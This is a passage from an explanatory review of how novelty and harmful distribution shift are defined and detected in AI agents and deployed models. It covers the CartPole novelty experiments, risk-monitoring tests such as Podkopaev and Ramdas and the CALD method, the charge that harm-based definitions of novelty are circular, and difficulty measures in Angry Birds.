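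To keep the test blind, one team designed the novelties and ran the tests, and a team from another organisation built the program without knowing what the novelties were or how the first team measured dissimilarity. The program simulates one or two steps ahead and selects pushes that tend to keep the pole upright and the cart away from the balls. For comparison, the first team trained a neural network using DQN, a standard method. The network kept the pole up about 80 per cent of the time in the normal world.

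The program's novelty detector uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate 100-year floods. A central theorem is that, under fairly mild conditions, the rescaled largest value in a large sample can follow only one of three families of distributions, whatever the distribution of the ordinary values. The team could therefore judge how unusual an extreme reading was without assuming much about the ordinary ones.

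They recorded the detector's 64 variables over the first 40 steps of 3,000 normal trials and fitted a Weibull curve to the 100 most extreme values of each variable. During a test, the program uses these curves to convert each reading into a probability of novelty, and adds up the probabilities at every step. It then compares the distribution of these sums over an episode with the distribution in normal episodes. Evidence accumulates from one episode to the next, so a small but lasting change can eventually trigger a report.

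Each trial had 200 episodes. The first ones were normal, and the program did not know how many there would be before the world changed. There were four kinds of novelty at three levels of difficulty, with 30 runs for each combination. The paper calls the balls "agents", so an agent novelty is a change in the balls. A trial is robust if the program's performance stays within its normal range.

| Kind of novelty | Example | Detection rate | Share of robust trials | Program's performance | DQN's performance |
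|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Balls of a new size or number | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Action | Balls that aim at the cart | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Relation | A tilted floor or different friction | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Interaction | Balls that coordinate with each other | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The detector never raised a false alarm before the world changed. A version that used bell curves instead of Weibull curves raised false alarms in 28 per cent of the agent trials and 23 per cent of the action trials. Boult and colleagues attribute these false alarms to variables that a bell curve fits badly, such as positions, which cannot go beyond the walls.

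### The nuisance test

The 2022 paper replaces the vague "significantly disagree" of the 2021 definition with a test that has two conditions. Agent regret is the share of the time that the program fails to keep the pole up, and the program is *robust* to a change if

|agent regret − its normal mean| < 2 standard deviations

The change is a nuisance if the program is robust to it and

|world regret − its normal mean| > 2 standard deviations

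World regret combines the time the pole stayed up with the true answer about whether the world was novel. The paper gives no formula for combining them. For example, suppose the program normally fails 10 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and after a change it fails 12 per cent of the time. The program is robust, because anything below 20 per cent is normal. If world regret adds 50 points for an unreported change, it rises to 62 and the change is a nuisance. If the program reports the change, world regret is 12 and the change is not a nuisance. Boult and colleagues call a change that is a nuisance only when it goes unreported "non-detection nuisance novelty".

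The first condition measures distance in both directions, so a change that makes balancing much easier can count against robustness. The paper recommends taking the normal mean and standard deviation from a near-optimal program if possible, but a poor program could then fall outside the normal range before anything had changed. If they come from the program's own record instead, as they do in the table, an erratic program has such a wide normal range that it may count as robust despite a large loss.

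### Detection and harm in the results

The detector found every agent novelty and every action novelty, although the two types did very different amounts of harm. It found the agent novelties after fewer than four episodes on average, even though they left the program within its normal range in 93 per cent of trials. The action novelties took the program out of that range in more than half of trials.

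Equally harmless changes can differ in how detectable they are. At the easiest level, the program was robust in 98 per cent of trials for both agent and interaction novelties, but the detector found all of the agent novelties and none of the interaction novelties. Detection depended on which variables the team had chosen to record. Small balls can get closer to a wall than any ball in training, so they show up in the position data. But the team had pooled the data from all the balls into single minimum and maximum values, which probably hid any coordination between the balls.

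However, calling the agent novelties harmless would be too strong. The program kept the pole up for 74 per cent of the time with these novelties and 90 per cent with interaction novelties, a difference of 32 steps per episode. At the hardest level it kept the pole up for only 64 per cent of the time, yet 88 per cent of those trials still counted as robust. Under Farid and colleagues' definition, any rise in expected cost, however small, would make these changes harmful.

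Within a single kind of novelty, more harmful changes could also be easier to detect. Action novelties at the easy, medium and hard levels reduced performance to 0.63, 0.44 and 0.32, and the detector needed about 15, 6 and 4 episodes to find them. These figures suggest that "hard" meant hard to cope with rather than hard to detect, although the paper describes the harder levels as smaller changes that are more difficult to detect.

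In the abstract, Boult and colleagues write that the system "detects many nuisance novelties". But they identify the relation and interaction novelties as the nuisances, and the detector found only about 4 of those in 180 runs. The claim makes sense if "nuisance" also covers the many agent novelties that left the program within its normal range. However, the program reported all of those, so they do not meet the paper's definition of a nuisance if world regret counts only lost balance and missed changes.

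The discussion of the results also uses the looser meaning. It calls relation and interaction novelties nuisances because robustness was close to 100 per cent, which meets only the first half of the test. Most would probably also meet the second half, because the program failed to report them, but the paper gives no figures for world regret.

### Other meanings of "nuisance"

Prijatelj and colleagues use the word for changes that activity-recognition software should tolerate. Suppose someone knocks a camera over, so that every video is now sideways, and the software keeps reporting new activities even though the people are doing familiar things. Reporting novelty is a mistake in this case, whereas the mistake in the CartPole study is failing to report it.

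The two uses conflict less than they seem to, because the two programs' reports mean different things. The CartPole program pushes the cart and separately reports that the world has changed. Activity-recognition software outputs "unknown activity" as its answer to the recognition task, and that answer is wrong for a sideways video of someone dancing. Software with a second output could label the activity "dancing" and also report that the camera had moved, which would meet both papers' criteria.

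*NovelGym* (2024), a set of grid-world tests based on the pogo-stick task, defines a nuisance more strictly, as a novelty that affects neither the agent's task nor its representation of the world. The green walls would not meet this definition for a robot that records colour. It is also unclear why a change that does meet it would be a novelty at all, since elsewhere the paper makes novelty depend on the agent's knowledge, perception and representations.

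| Source | A novelty is a nuisance if |
|---|---|
| 2021 framework | World regret and observation regret significantly disagree |
| Three-dimensional CartPole, formal test | The agent is robust but world regret is abnormal |
| Three-dimensional CartPole, discussion | The agent performs as well as before |
| Prijatelj and colleagues | It is irrelevant to the task |
| *NovelGym* | It affects neither the task nor the agent's representation of the world |
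| Balloch | It leaves the optimal solution unchanged |
| Goel and colleagues | Knowing about it leads to no better plan |

### Reasons to report harmless changes

A change that is harmless in one task may matter in another. For example, a weaker push would probably matter if the cart also had to stop at a mark.

A harmless change can also make a later one worse. Suppose the push force in the two-dimensional CartPole falls from 10 to 6 and the pole stays up. A steady sideways force of 8 then begins. A push of 10 could counter it, but a push of 6 cannot, so the pole falls. Someone who had recorded only harmful changes would blame the sideways force alone. Reporting the weaker push earlier would have given the owner a chance to restore it before the pole fell.

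Agents also differ in which changes they can tolerate. *NovelGym* gives the example of a flipped floor plan, which may trouble an agent that relies on the old layout but not one that navigates with a laser scanner. If only the laser-guided agent is running, a harm-based monitor would report nothing, and the owner may later install the layout-dependent agent without any warning. The three-dimensional CartPole results are weaker evidence that tolerance differs between agents, because the DQN network did worse than the lookahead program on three of the four kinds of novelty but was probably worse in the normal world too.

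Sometimes nobody can yet tell whether a change is harmless. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined how chest X-ray data changed when COVID-19 emerged, and found that performance was a poor guide to whether the data had changed. It recommends monitoring the data as well, especially where getting expert labels to check performance in real time is too expensive. A supporter of harm-based definitions could argue that a monitor should ignore changes that don't affect performance, but only where someone is measuring performance.

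At the end of their 2022 paper, Boult and colleagues also favour monitoring things that seem irrelevant to the task. Their detector had missed changes because the team had not recorded the right variables.

### The cost of needless alarms

An alarm usually prompts someone to act. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), it may lead the operator to stop using a model and retrain it. If the change was harmless, the operator has taken a working system out of service unnecessarily. Even in the CartPole study, the program slowed down when it judged the world to be novel, because it switched to its two-step simulation.

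*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Suppose the hospital begins to see more young adults. The training data included plenty of them, and their risk is lower and easier to predict, so staff do not need an alarm. They would need one if the new patients were much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe were especially dangerous to children. A monitor that only checks whether the patients' data still follow the old distribution could raise an alarm about the young adults too.

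Some researchers therefore count it as correct not to report a harmless change. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) does this in tests of monitors for models that classify the rows of a table. The paper calls a shift benign if accuracy falls by no more than about 4.8 percentage points. One benign shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points, and a monitor lost marks for reporting it. In the CartPole study, a program would have lost marks for not reporting such a change.

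The limit of 4.8 points comes from a statistical bound for samples of 1,280 cases, not from a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Four times as many cases would halve it to 2.4 points. Four of the seven benign shifts would then count as harmful, and failing to flag them would count as a mistake, although neither the models nor the shifts had changed.

The amount of evidence of harm needed to report a change should depend on the action the report triggers. Suppose sending an engineer to the delivery robot costs €100, and early warning of a change that later proves harmful saves €2,000. A visit is then worthwhile if more than one in twenty reported changes prove harmful. If a log entry costs only €1, logging is worthwhile if more than one in two thousand do. The owner could therefore reasonably log the green walls without sending an engineer.

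*WATCH* divides the work in a similar way between two monitors. The first tracks only the inputs, such as the patients' ages. When it detects a shift, it starts an adjustment that gives more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones, but doesn't raise an alarm. The second tracks both the inputs and the prediction errors, and raises an alarm for retraining if the errors remain more unusual than the adjustment can explain. The first monitor's record then helps to find the cause. If the first monitor had detected nothing when the second raised the alarm, Prinster and colleagues infer that the patients are much the same as before but the relation between their data and sepsis has changed.

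## Can harm be detected before its costs are known?

Prinster and colleagues' sepsis monitor can raise its alarm only after staff know which predictions were wrong. Any monitor that responds to harm has a similar delay. The delivery robot has to drive onto the polished floor before its loss goes up. A bank that approves loans with software may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, because the borrower must first repay or default. Risk monitoring tracks loss instead of regret, so it does not also require the loss that the best alternative would have produced.

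### Watching the average loss

A model's *risk* is its expected loss, such as the share of its predictions that are wrong. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue that a monitor should ignore any shift that leaves the risk roughly unchanged, because needless alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run.

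They treat the problem as a statistical test. Write R₀ for the risk on the original data and Rᵢ for the risk on the i-th case after deployment. The *running risk* after t cases is the average so far:

running risk at t = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t) ÷ t

The test starts from a null hypothesis, which it rejects only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Here the null hypothesis is that no harmful shift ever happens:

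running risk at t ≤ R₀ + tolerance, for every t

The user chooses how large a drop in performance to tolerate, for example five percentage points of accuracy. A shift that causes no larger drop is benign, however different the new data look.

Nobody can observe these risks directly, so the monitor calculates an upper bound on R₀ from a labelled sample of old data and a lower bound on the running risk from the losses so far. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. Suppose the delivery robot was late on 10 per cent of 1,000 test trips. With a 5 per cent chance of error, a standard formula gives an upper bound of 13.9 per cent. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm once the lower bound on the robot's share of late trips since deployment exceeds 18.9 per cent.

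The robot detector of Farid and colleagues also compares new costs with a bound on the old ones, but only for a single batch of runs. A deployed model needs constant checking, which ordinary tests are not designed for. A test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate has that rate only if the user runs it once, on a sample whose size they fixed in advance. Someone who repeats it after every delivery will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a lower bound that holds at all times simultaneously, so the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee covers any kind of shift, and the labels can arrive late, in batches, but the cases must be independent and the loss must have a fixed minimum and maximum.

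One drawback is that a long good record hides a recent decline. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips and is late on 10 per cent of them, as before. Then someone polishes the floor, and the robot is late on 30 per cent of its trips. The running risk does not pass 15 per cent until 334 trips later. Until then the null hypothesis is still true, so an alarm would count as false. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee, about the average time until a false alarm instead of the chance that one ever happens.

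### Making do with fewer labels

True labels are often expensive, because an expert has to supply them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* keeps the same null hypothesis but gets more out of each label. A second model guesses the labels of the unlabelled cases. It can be a large language model, or even the deployed model itself. Its guesses may be wrong in a systematic way, so the method checks them against a small number of true labels. In the simplest version,

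estimated risk = loss on the unlabelled cases, using guessed labels + correction

where the correction is the loss on the labelled cases using their true labels, minus the loss on the same cases using guessed labels.

Suppose a chatbot answers medical questions, and a second model judges 20 per cent of 1,500 answers to be wrong. Doctors check another 100 answers and find 25 mistakes, while the second model flags only 18 of the same 100 as wrong. The second model undercounts by 7 points, so the estimated risk is 27 per cent. This estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, because the correction removes its bias. Poor judgements make the estimate noisier, so the full method weights them and uses past data to adjust the weight.

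In the main tests, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step. One test added increasing noise to the pictures given to an image classifier. Another gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 onwards.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with true and guessed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
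| Language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The guessed labels cut the delay from 200 steps to 160 in the image task and from 250 to 220 in the language task. Better guesses helped more. With a fixed weight, an alarm in the language task took 528 steps on average when the guesses came from a model with three billion parameters, and 461 when they came from GPT-4.1. A monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm during the image test.

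These savings are useful, but the alarms still came long after the harm began. The image classifier handled more than 2,500 pictures between passing the limit and setting off the alarm. The default settings also allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, and lowering that chance would have delayed the alarms further.

### Predicting the errors

Sometimes labels arrive too late or not at all. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) handle this by replacing the true losses with predicted ones. They use old labelled data to train a second model that predicts how large the first model's errors will be, and they flag every case whose predicted error is above a chosen threshold. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases and raises an alarm when it is clear that this share exceeds the original share of cases with large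 errors by more than a set tolerance.

The second model can be inaccurate as long as it usually separates large errors from small ones. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. They trained the first model on data with parts missing, such as most of the houses above the median on some feature, then created a shift by gradually putting the missing parts back. The error predictors explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in the errors. Even so, the researchers could choose thresholds on the old data so that fewer than 20 per cent of the flagged cases had small errors. After the shift, this figure was almost always below 25 per cent, though it sometimes reached 40. The predictors caught between 40 and 90 per cent of the large errors.

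The guarantee against false alarms now requires that flagged cases with small errors do not become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests. A larger violation is easy to imagine. Suppose the first model often misprices farmhouses, so the second model flags all of them. If an estate agent starts selling many simple, modern farmhouses that the first model prices well, the share of flagged cases rises and may set off a false alarm.

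The assumption also does not cover missed alarms. If the first model starts to misprice city flats, which it used to price well, the second model will keep predicting small errors for them, so the monitor will not raise an alarm.

### Making a model disagree with itself

Nguyen and colleagues get a signal from the deployed model itself, without training an error predictor. Their monitor, CALD (calibrated anchor-loss disagreement), works with *tabular foundation models*, which classify the rows of a table. Developers train such a model once, on millions of artificial tables. A hospital can then use it to classify new patient records without further training, by supplying records with known diagnoses as examples. The study used two of these models, TabPFN and TabICL.

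CALD needs 128 more old records with known diagnoses, called the *anchor*, and a batch of 128 new records without diagnoses. It first stores the model's answers for the new records. Then it trains the last part of the model for 50 small steps to give correct answers on the anchor while giving answers on the new records that differ from the stored ones. Finally, CALD measures the loss on the anchor.

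If the new patients resemble the anchor patients, the two goals conflict. Any adjustment that changes a new patient's diagnosis from "ill" to "healthy" also pushes similar anchor patients towards "healthy", which is wrong for them, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new patients are very different, the model can change its answers about them without much effect on the anchor patients, and the anchor loss falls. An unusually *low* anchor loss therefore indicates a shift. To establish what counts as unusual, CALD runs the same procedure on 50 batches of old data, and it raises an alarm if the new batch's loss is lower than about 95 per cent of the losses from those batches.

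The conflict can be written as a formula. In one training step of size η, the anchor loss changes by approximately

−η‖gₐ‖² − η⟨gₐ, gₑ⟩

Here gₐ is the gradient of the anchor loss, the direction of adjustment that raises it fastest, and gₑ is the gradient of the disagreement loss. The first term is the improvement from training on the anchor alone. When the gradients point in opposing directions, the product ⟨gₐ, gₑ⟩ is negative and cancels some or all of that improvement. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the disagreement goal, CALD did no better than chance on any of the five datasets, so the signal comes from this conflict.

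They also prove that the anchor loss is lower on average after a sufficiently extreme shift, but none of the ten datasets they checked met the proof's condition. When they measured the products directly, the difference between old and new data had the predicted sign on nine of the ten. The case for CALD on ordinary shifts is therefore experimental. Linking CALD to harm also requires experiments, because the procedure does not use the model's loss on the new records.

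### Fourteen datasets

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD against 15 other scores on 14 datasets, each split into old and new data. They counted the shift from old to new as harmful if the model's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which made seven shifts harmful and seven benign. In one dataset, the old data were census records of men and the new data were records of women, and accuracy at predicting income rose by 9.4 points. Another had a bank's sales calls from before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, and accuracy fell by 4.4 points. A third had forests at 2,000 to 2,500 metres as the old data and forests above 3,000 metres as the new, and accuracy fell by 83.5 points.

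The table gives averages over the seven datasets in each group. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a standard measure of how different two samples are. Plain confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. GradOrth compares the model's internal representation of new rows with the main patterns in its representations of old ones.

| Monitor | Harmful batches flagged | Benign batches left alone |
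|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Plain confidence | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

MMD flagged nearly all the harmful shifts, but it also flagged 83 per cent of the benign batches. The H-divergence baseline performed similarly. This baseline is a classifier trained to tell old data from new, not the decision-based measure of the same name by Zhao and colleagues.

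With TabICL, CALD did better than MMD but still raised false alarms for 43 per cent of the benign batches. With either model, it flagged almost every batch of the bank's later calls. It did the same on a dataset of diabetes patients, where the old data were emergency admissions and the new data were planned ones, although accuracy was 2.3 points higher on the new data. Yet with TabPFN, this shift lowered the anchor loss about five times as much as a change of hospital did in a set of tissue images, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points. In a simpler test with artificial data, CALD ignored a small harmless shift but flagged larger ones.

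CALD's advantage over plain confidence is also less secure than it appears in the table. It comes entirely from the census records, where CALD never raised an alarm and plain confidence always did. Without that dataset, plain confidence raised no alarm on 52 per cent of the benign batches, and CALD with TabICL raised none on 50 per cent. Plain confidence probably raised its alarms on the census data because the model had become *more* confident about the new records. In a separate test, a monitor that counted only falls in confidence raised no alarms on them. CALD is also slower, taking about 3 seconds per batch with TabICL and 8 with TabPFN, while every baseline took less than one.

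For these results, Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's training step size separately for each dataset, using data they knew had shifted. A hospital would not have such data, and CALD's guarantee against false alarms does not cover this procedure. One fixed step size gave almost the same average performance but did much worse on one set of images. With this setting, false alarms on unshifted data averaged between 6.4 and 6.8 per cent, within the guaranteed limit of 7. But that guarantee applies only when the data have not shifted, so it does not limit alarms over benign shifts.

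The scores also depend heavily on the 4.8-point line, which comes from the number of cases in the sample and not from what users care about:

√(ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1,280) ≈ 0.048

With four times as many cases and the same accuracy figures, the threshold for harm would be 2.4 points, and four of the shifts classed as benign would count as harmful. MMD would then flag 91 per cent of the harmful batches and CALD with TabICL 78 per cent, although both monitors' decisions would be unchanged. CALD would still flag fewer of the remaining benign batches, leaving 62 per cent unflagged compared with 22 per cent for MMD.

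### Adding a confidence signal

To reduce the false alarms, Nguyen and colleagues combined CALD with a second signal, a fall in the model's average confidence. The combined monitor raises an alarm only if both signals do, so it can only remove CALD's alarms. They tested it with TabPFN and a fixed step size on 15 datasets, the original 14 plus a second version of the tissue images.

| Monitor | Benign batches left alone | Harmful batches flagged |
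|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fall in confidence alone | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Both required | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Adding the confidence signal raised correct silence from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered detection of harmful changes only from 0.80 to 0.77. CALD alone always raised a false alarm on the planned hospital admissions, and the combined monitor never did. The bank's calls remained a problem because the model was much less confident about the later calls, although its accuracy did not fall much.

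The middle row makes the case for the combination look weaker. A fall in confidence alone caught 97 per cent of the harmful batches. Also requiring a signal from CALD raised the rate of correct silence by 7 points but lowered the detection rate by 20. On these datasets, confidence alone would be the better choice unless false alarms caused serious problems.

Confidence is useful only if it falls when the model starts making mistakes. A model that is confidently wrong about the new data will not set off the confidence signal or the combined monitor, which needs both signals.

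### Two equally large shifts

Monitors without labels fail to distinguish difference from harm for a more basic reason. Suppose a hospital's software is right about every adult and teenager but wrong about every infant. The table shows the mix of patients before and after two possible shifts.

| | Adults | Teenagers | Infants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| More teenagers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% |
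| More infants | 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% |

Both shifts replace 20 per cent of the patients, so they are equally large by total variation distance. Adding teenagers does no harm, but adding infants lowers accuracy by 20 points.

A lemma in the appendix to Nguyen and colleagues' paper gives the general rule. Call the set of all cases that the model gets wrong its *mistake region*, where a case is an input together with its true label. Then

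accuracy drop = new probability of the mistake region − old probability of the mistake region

Moving probability among cases the model gets right doesn't change its accuracy, but it can greatly change a measure of difference. CALD's anchor loss also responds to these shifts, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute its false alarms to this.

The lemma itself writes the drop as an average over the old data:

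accuracy drop = average of (r − 1) × error

where error is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and r is how many times as common a case is in the new data as in the old. When infants go from 10 to 30 per cent of patients, r is 3 for them, and the drop is 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. This form assumes that both distributions have densities, and that every kind of case in the new data could already occur in the old. If the hospital starts to admit a kind of patient it never had before, r is undefined, but the simple subtraction still works.

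In this example, the hospital could tell the two shifts apart without new labels. It knows from its old records that the software fails on infants, so it only has to count them. The error predictor of Amoukou and colleagues does something similar automatically. This works as long as the software keeps making mistakes on the same kinds of patient.

Counting patients does not reveal the harm if the right diagnosis changes for patients who look the same as before. Suppose the mix stays at 80, 10 and 10 per cent, but a new strain of a virus means that symptoms which used to be harmless in teenagers are now a sign of serious illness. The software is now wrong about all the teenagers, and its accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent. If the records look exactly as they did before, a monitor that receives only the records must raise an alarm equally often whether accuracy is 90 per cent or 80, because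 its input is the same in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues present this limit as a consequence of their lemma, but the lemma is only an equation for the drop in accuracy.

They also showed this experimentally. On ten datasets, they changed the correct answers and left the rows as they were. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but CALD's ability to distinguish the new batches from the old ones barely changed on nine of the ten. It improved on the tenth, the forest data, only because the sampling had slightly altered the rows as well. They then changed how common each class was. This had little effect on accuracy, but CALD detected the change strongly on seven of the ten datasets.

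The polished floor is a change of the same kind, so no monitor that relies on the camera and the laser scanner can warn the robot before it starts to skid. The owner could have the robot brake gently at the start of each corridor, which would take a second or two and reveal the polish. A hospital could similarly have a doctor re-examine a few patients every day. Some of them would have to be chosen at random, whether or not anything looked unusual. If the hospital saved money by re-examining patients only after a label-free monitor raised an alarm, the new strain of the virus might never prompt a check.

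## Does the definition make novelty the same as failure?

If novelty is defined by harm, explaining a failure by novelty seems circular. When the delivery robot skids on the polished floor and arrives late, its owner may explain that the floor was novel. But if "novel" only means that the robot did badly there, the owner has said that the robot did badly because it did badly. This charge of circularity combines several objections, and a change to the definition that answers one may not answer another.

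### An empty explanation

Requiring a change as well as harm partly solves the problem. "The robot was late because the floor was novel" then means that something about the floor changed, and that without the change the robot would have been on time. This rules out the possibility that the robot has always been slow in that corridor. It still explains little, because it leaves out the floor polish. Nobody could have used it to predict the delay either, since the only evidence for it is the late delivery.

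It helps more to judge the harm by a different agent. Suppose the owner sends a second robot of the same model down the corridor before the first one, and calls the floor novel if that second robot skids. The definition no longer includes the first robot's delay, so the floor's novelty can help explain the delay or even predict it. The explanation can also be false. If the second robot has no trouble, the first robot's delay may have another cause, such as worn tyres.

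### Robust and incompetent agents

Suppose the owner buys a robot with rubber wheels that never skids. The floor is not novel if we judge by this robot's performance, and neither is any other change it can handle. If novelty is whatever harms the agent under test, every agent does badly on every novelty it meets, so nobody can measure its robustness to novelty. Requiring that novelty also involve a change doesn't help, because the changes the robot handles are still left out of the test.

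A fixed reference agent does help. In the SAIL-ON programme, each trial also included a baseline agent with no means of adapting to novelty. One of the scores that Holder and colleagues describe is

performance task improvement = agent's performance ÷ (agent's performance + baseline's performance)

with both performances measured after the change. If the baseline now makes 40 per cent of its deliveries on time and the rubber-wheeled robot makes 80 per cent, the score is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 would mean that the robot did no better than the baseline. SAIL-ON did not use the baseline to decide which changes were novel, but a harm-based definition could. The floor would then be novel because the baseline skids on it, and the other robot could be robust to it. SAIL-ON did find agents that novelty left unharmed, because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed.

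An incompetent agent raises the opposite problem. If high regret alone counted as novelty, everything would be novel to a robot that gets lost on every trip. Measuring the *increase* in regret solves this, as it did for the repainted walls, but creates a milder problem. If the robot is already late on every trip, no change can make it late more often, so nothing is novel to it. A robot that is late on 90 per cent of its trips can get worse by at most 10 percentage points, so it may look more resilient than a good robot whose performance can drop further. Using a competent reference agent avoids both problems.

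### Learning and luck

After a week of skidding, the robot learns to take the carpeted route and its regret returns to zero. It would be odd to conclude that the floor was never novel. The simplest reply is to define novelty relative to the robot at a particular time, so that the floor was novel for the robot as it was on Monday. Dissimilarity-based definitions also need to specify a time, because under them the floor stops being novel once the robot has experienced it, whether or not the robot has learned to deal with it.

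A reference agent that never learns gives a more stable answer about whether a change is novel. The CartPole program of Boult and colleagues keeps its old model of the world, so a change that harms its performance now will still harm it later. Researchers can therefore study learning as a response to novelty. For example, Balloch counts the steps from a change until the agent's performance settles. That count would make little sense if the agent's learning meant that the change had never been novel.

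Bad luck can also look like novelty. If the robot is normally late on one trip in ten, it has a 10 per cent chance of being late on the first trip after the walls turn green, even if the colour has no effect. Averaging over many trials largely answers this objection. If the robot is late on 30 of its next 100 trips, the chance of luck alone causing that many late trips is less than one in a million.

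But an average can't identify the cause, because the painters may have come in the same week as the Christmas parcels. A simulator such as CartPole avoids such coincidences. Simulators can also replay an event that happens only once in the real world, such as a flood, so that there are several results to average.

### Four combinations of change and regret

Published experiments provide examples of change with regret, change without regret, regret without change, and neither, so a definition that requires both change and regret has no redundant condition.

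| | Regret | No regret |
|---|---|---|
| Change | A steady sideways force in CartPole, which makes the old program drop the pole | A moderately stronger or weaker push in CartPole, with which the old program still balances the pole |
| No change | The 127 training images that one classifier gets wrong | The other 49,873 training images, which it gets right |

The bottom row comes from Guérin and colleagues. A misclassified image involves regret because the right label was available and would have incurred no loss. The 2021 framework also has a cell for regret without novelty. When a definition requires both conditions, only the top left cell counts as novel, so novelty is not the same as failure or change. Relatedly, Dario and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection at best "a rough proxy for actual model errors".

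The two conditions, change and regret, can occur together by coincidence, so they are not quite enough. Guérin and colleagues show a picture of a frog that the classifier gets wrong before anyone alters it. If someone brightens the picture and the classifier is still wrong, there is both a change and regret, although the brightening did no harm. Measuring the increase in regret excludes this case, because the regret is the same before and after the brightening.

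### The choice of reference agent

Even with these replies, novelty still depends on an agent and a task. The lookahead program in the 2021 CartPole experiment coped with reasonable changes in gravity, so if it is the reference agent, those changes are not novel. But Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, found that neural networks trained at one value of gravity and tested at another needed more layers to reach a high score, especially when gravity had increased. If a small network is the reference agent, stronger gravity may well be novel. They also give the example of a big rock, which matters to a robot vacuum cleaner if it is in the way, but not to a bulldozer.

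A fixed reference agent can also hide harm, for example if the green walls confuse the delivery robot but not the reference robot. So a reference agent is useful for comparing robots but may be the wrong standard for monitoring a single robot. An owner who wants to know whether a particular robot is doing worse should compare its current performance with its past performance, as Farid and colleagues do. The objection about robust agents matters less in that case, because the owner may not want an alarm about a change that the robot can handle.

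*NovelGym* calls for scores that work for any kind of agent and that compare an agent that can handle novelty with one that can't but has otherwise similar abilities. A difference in their performance is then more likely to come from how they handle novelty than from general skill.

### Comparing solutions before and after

Some researchers have tried to estimate how hard a change will be before the agent under test encounters it, without using that agent at all. If this worked, a test could refute the claim that the agent failed because the change was hard.

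Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, used Science Birds, a copy of the game Angry Birds in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They call a sequence of shots that clears a level a solution, and compare the solutions that exist before and after a change:

distance = (solutions before − solutions after + total distance between matched solutions) ÷ the larger number of solutions

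The distance between two matched solutions is 0 if the shots are identical and at most 1. The method matches only solutions with the same number of shots and then adds up the results. As printed, the formula divides by the number of solutions twice. Scores as high as the published ones would then be impossible for levels with several solutions, so the published scores presumably come from dividing only once.

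Suppose any one of ten shots can clear a level. If a change leaves six working, the distance is (10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 0.4. If all ten still work and five new ones do too, the distance is (10 − 15) ÷ 15, or about −0.33. Nikonova and colleagues class a change as easy if the distance is zero or less, medium if it is above zero and up to 0.3, and hard if it is higher.

Nobody can list every solution, so the researchers had 50 randomly initialised agents explore 100 levels with and without each change. They then tested agents designed to cope with novelty on more than 1,000 levels for each of twelve changes. The table shows how much the average share of levels passed rose or fell, in percentage points.

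| Predicted difficulty | Effect of each change | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +20, −5, −7, −13 | −1 |
| Medium | −2, −7, −9, −17, −19 | −11 |
| Hard | −10, −13, −35 | −19 |

The averages are in the predicted order, and the method rated the one change that helped the agents as "easy". But it was much less reliable for individual changes. One "easy" change did as much harm as one of the "hard" ones, and two "medium" changes did more harm than two of the three "hard" ones. The *rank correlation* between distance and harm is 0.57. It would be 1 if the changes were in the same order on both measures, and about 0 if the measures were unrelated. It falls to 0.28 without the most harmful change and the helpful one. Nikonova and colleagues' conclusion that the method predicts difficulty "with high accuracy" is too strong.

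The method does not need the agent under test, but it does need the agents that explored the levels, which act as its reference. Suppose fifteen new shots replace the ten old ones, and each old shot is 0.3 away from the nearest new one. The distance is (10 − 15 + 3) ÷ 15, or about −0.13, so the change counts as easy. A random player will find a solution more often, but an agent that has memorised the ten old shots will fail every time.

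### How hard a change is to notice

*The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) measures how hard it is to *detect* a change in Angry Birds. The changed objects look the same but behave differently. For example, wooden blocks may become bouncier, which a player can discover only by making them move.

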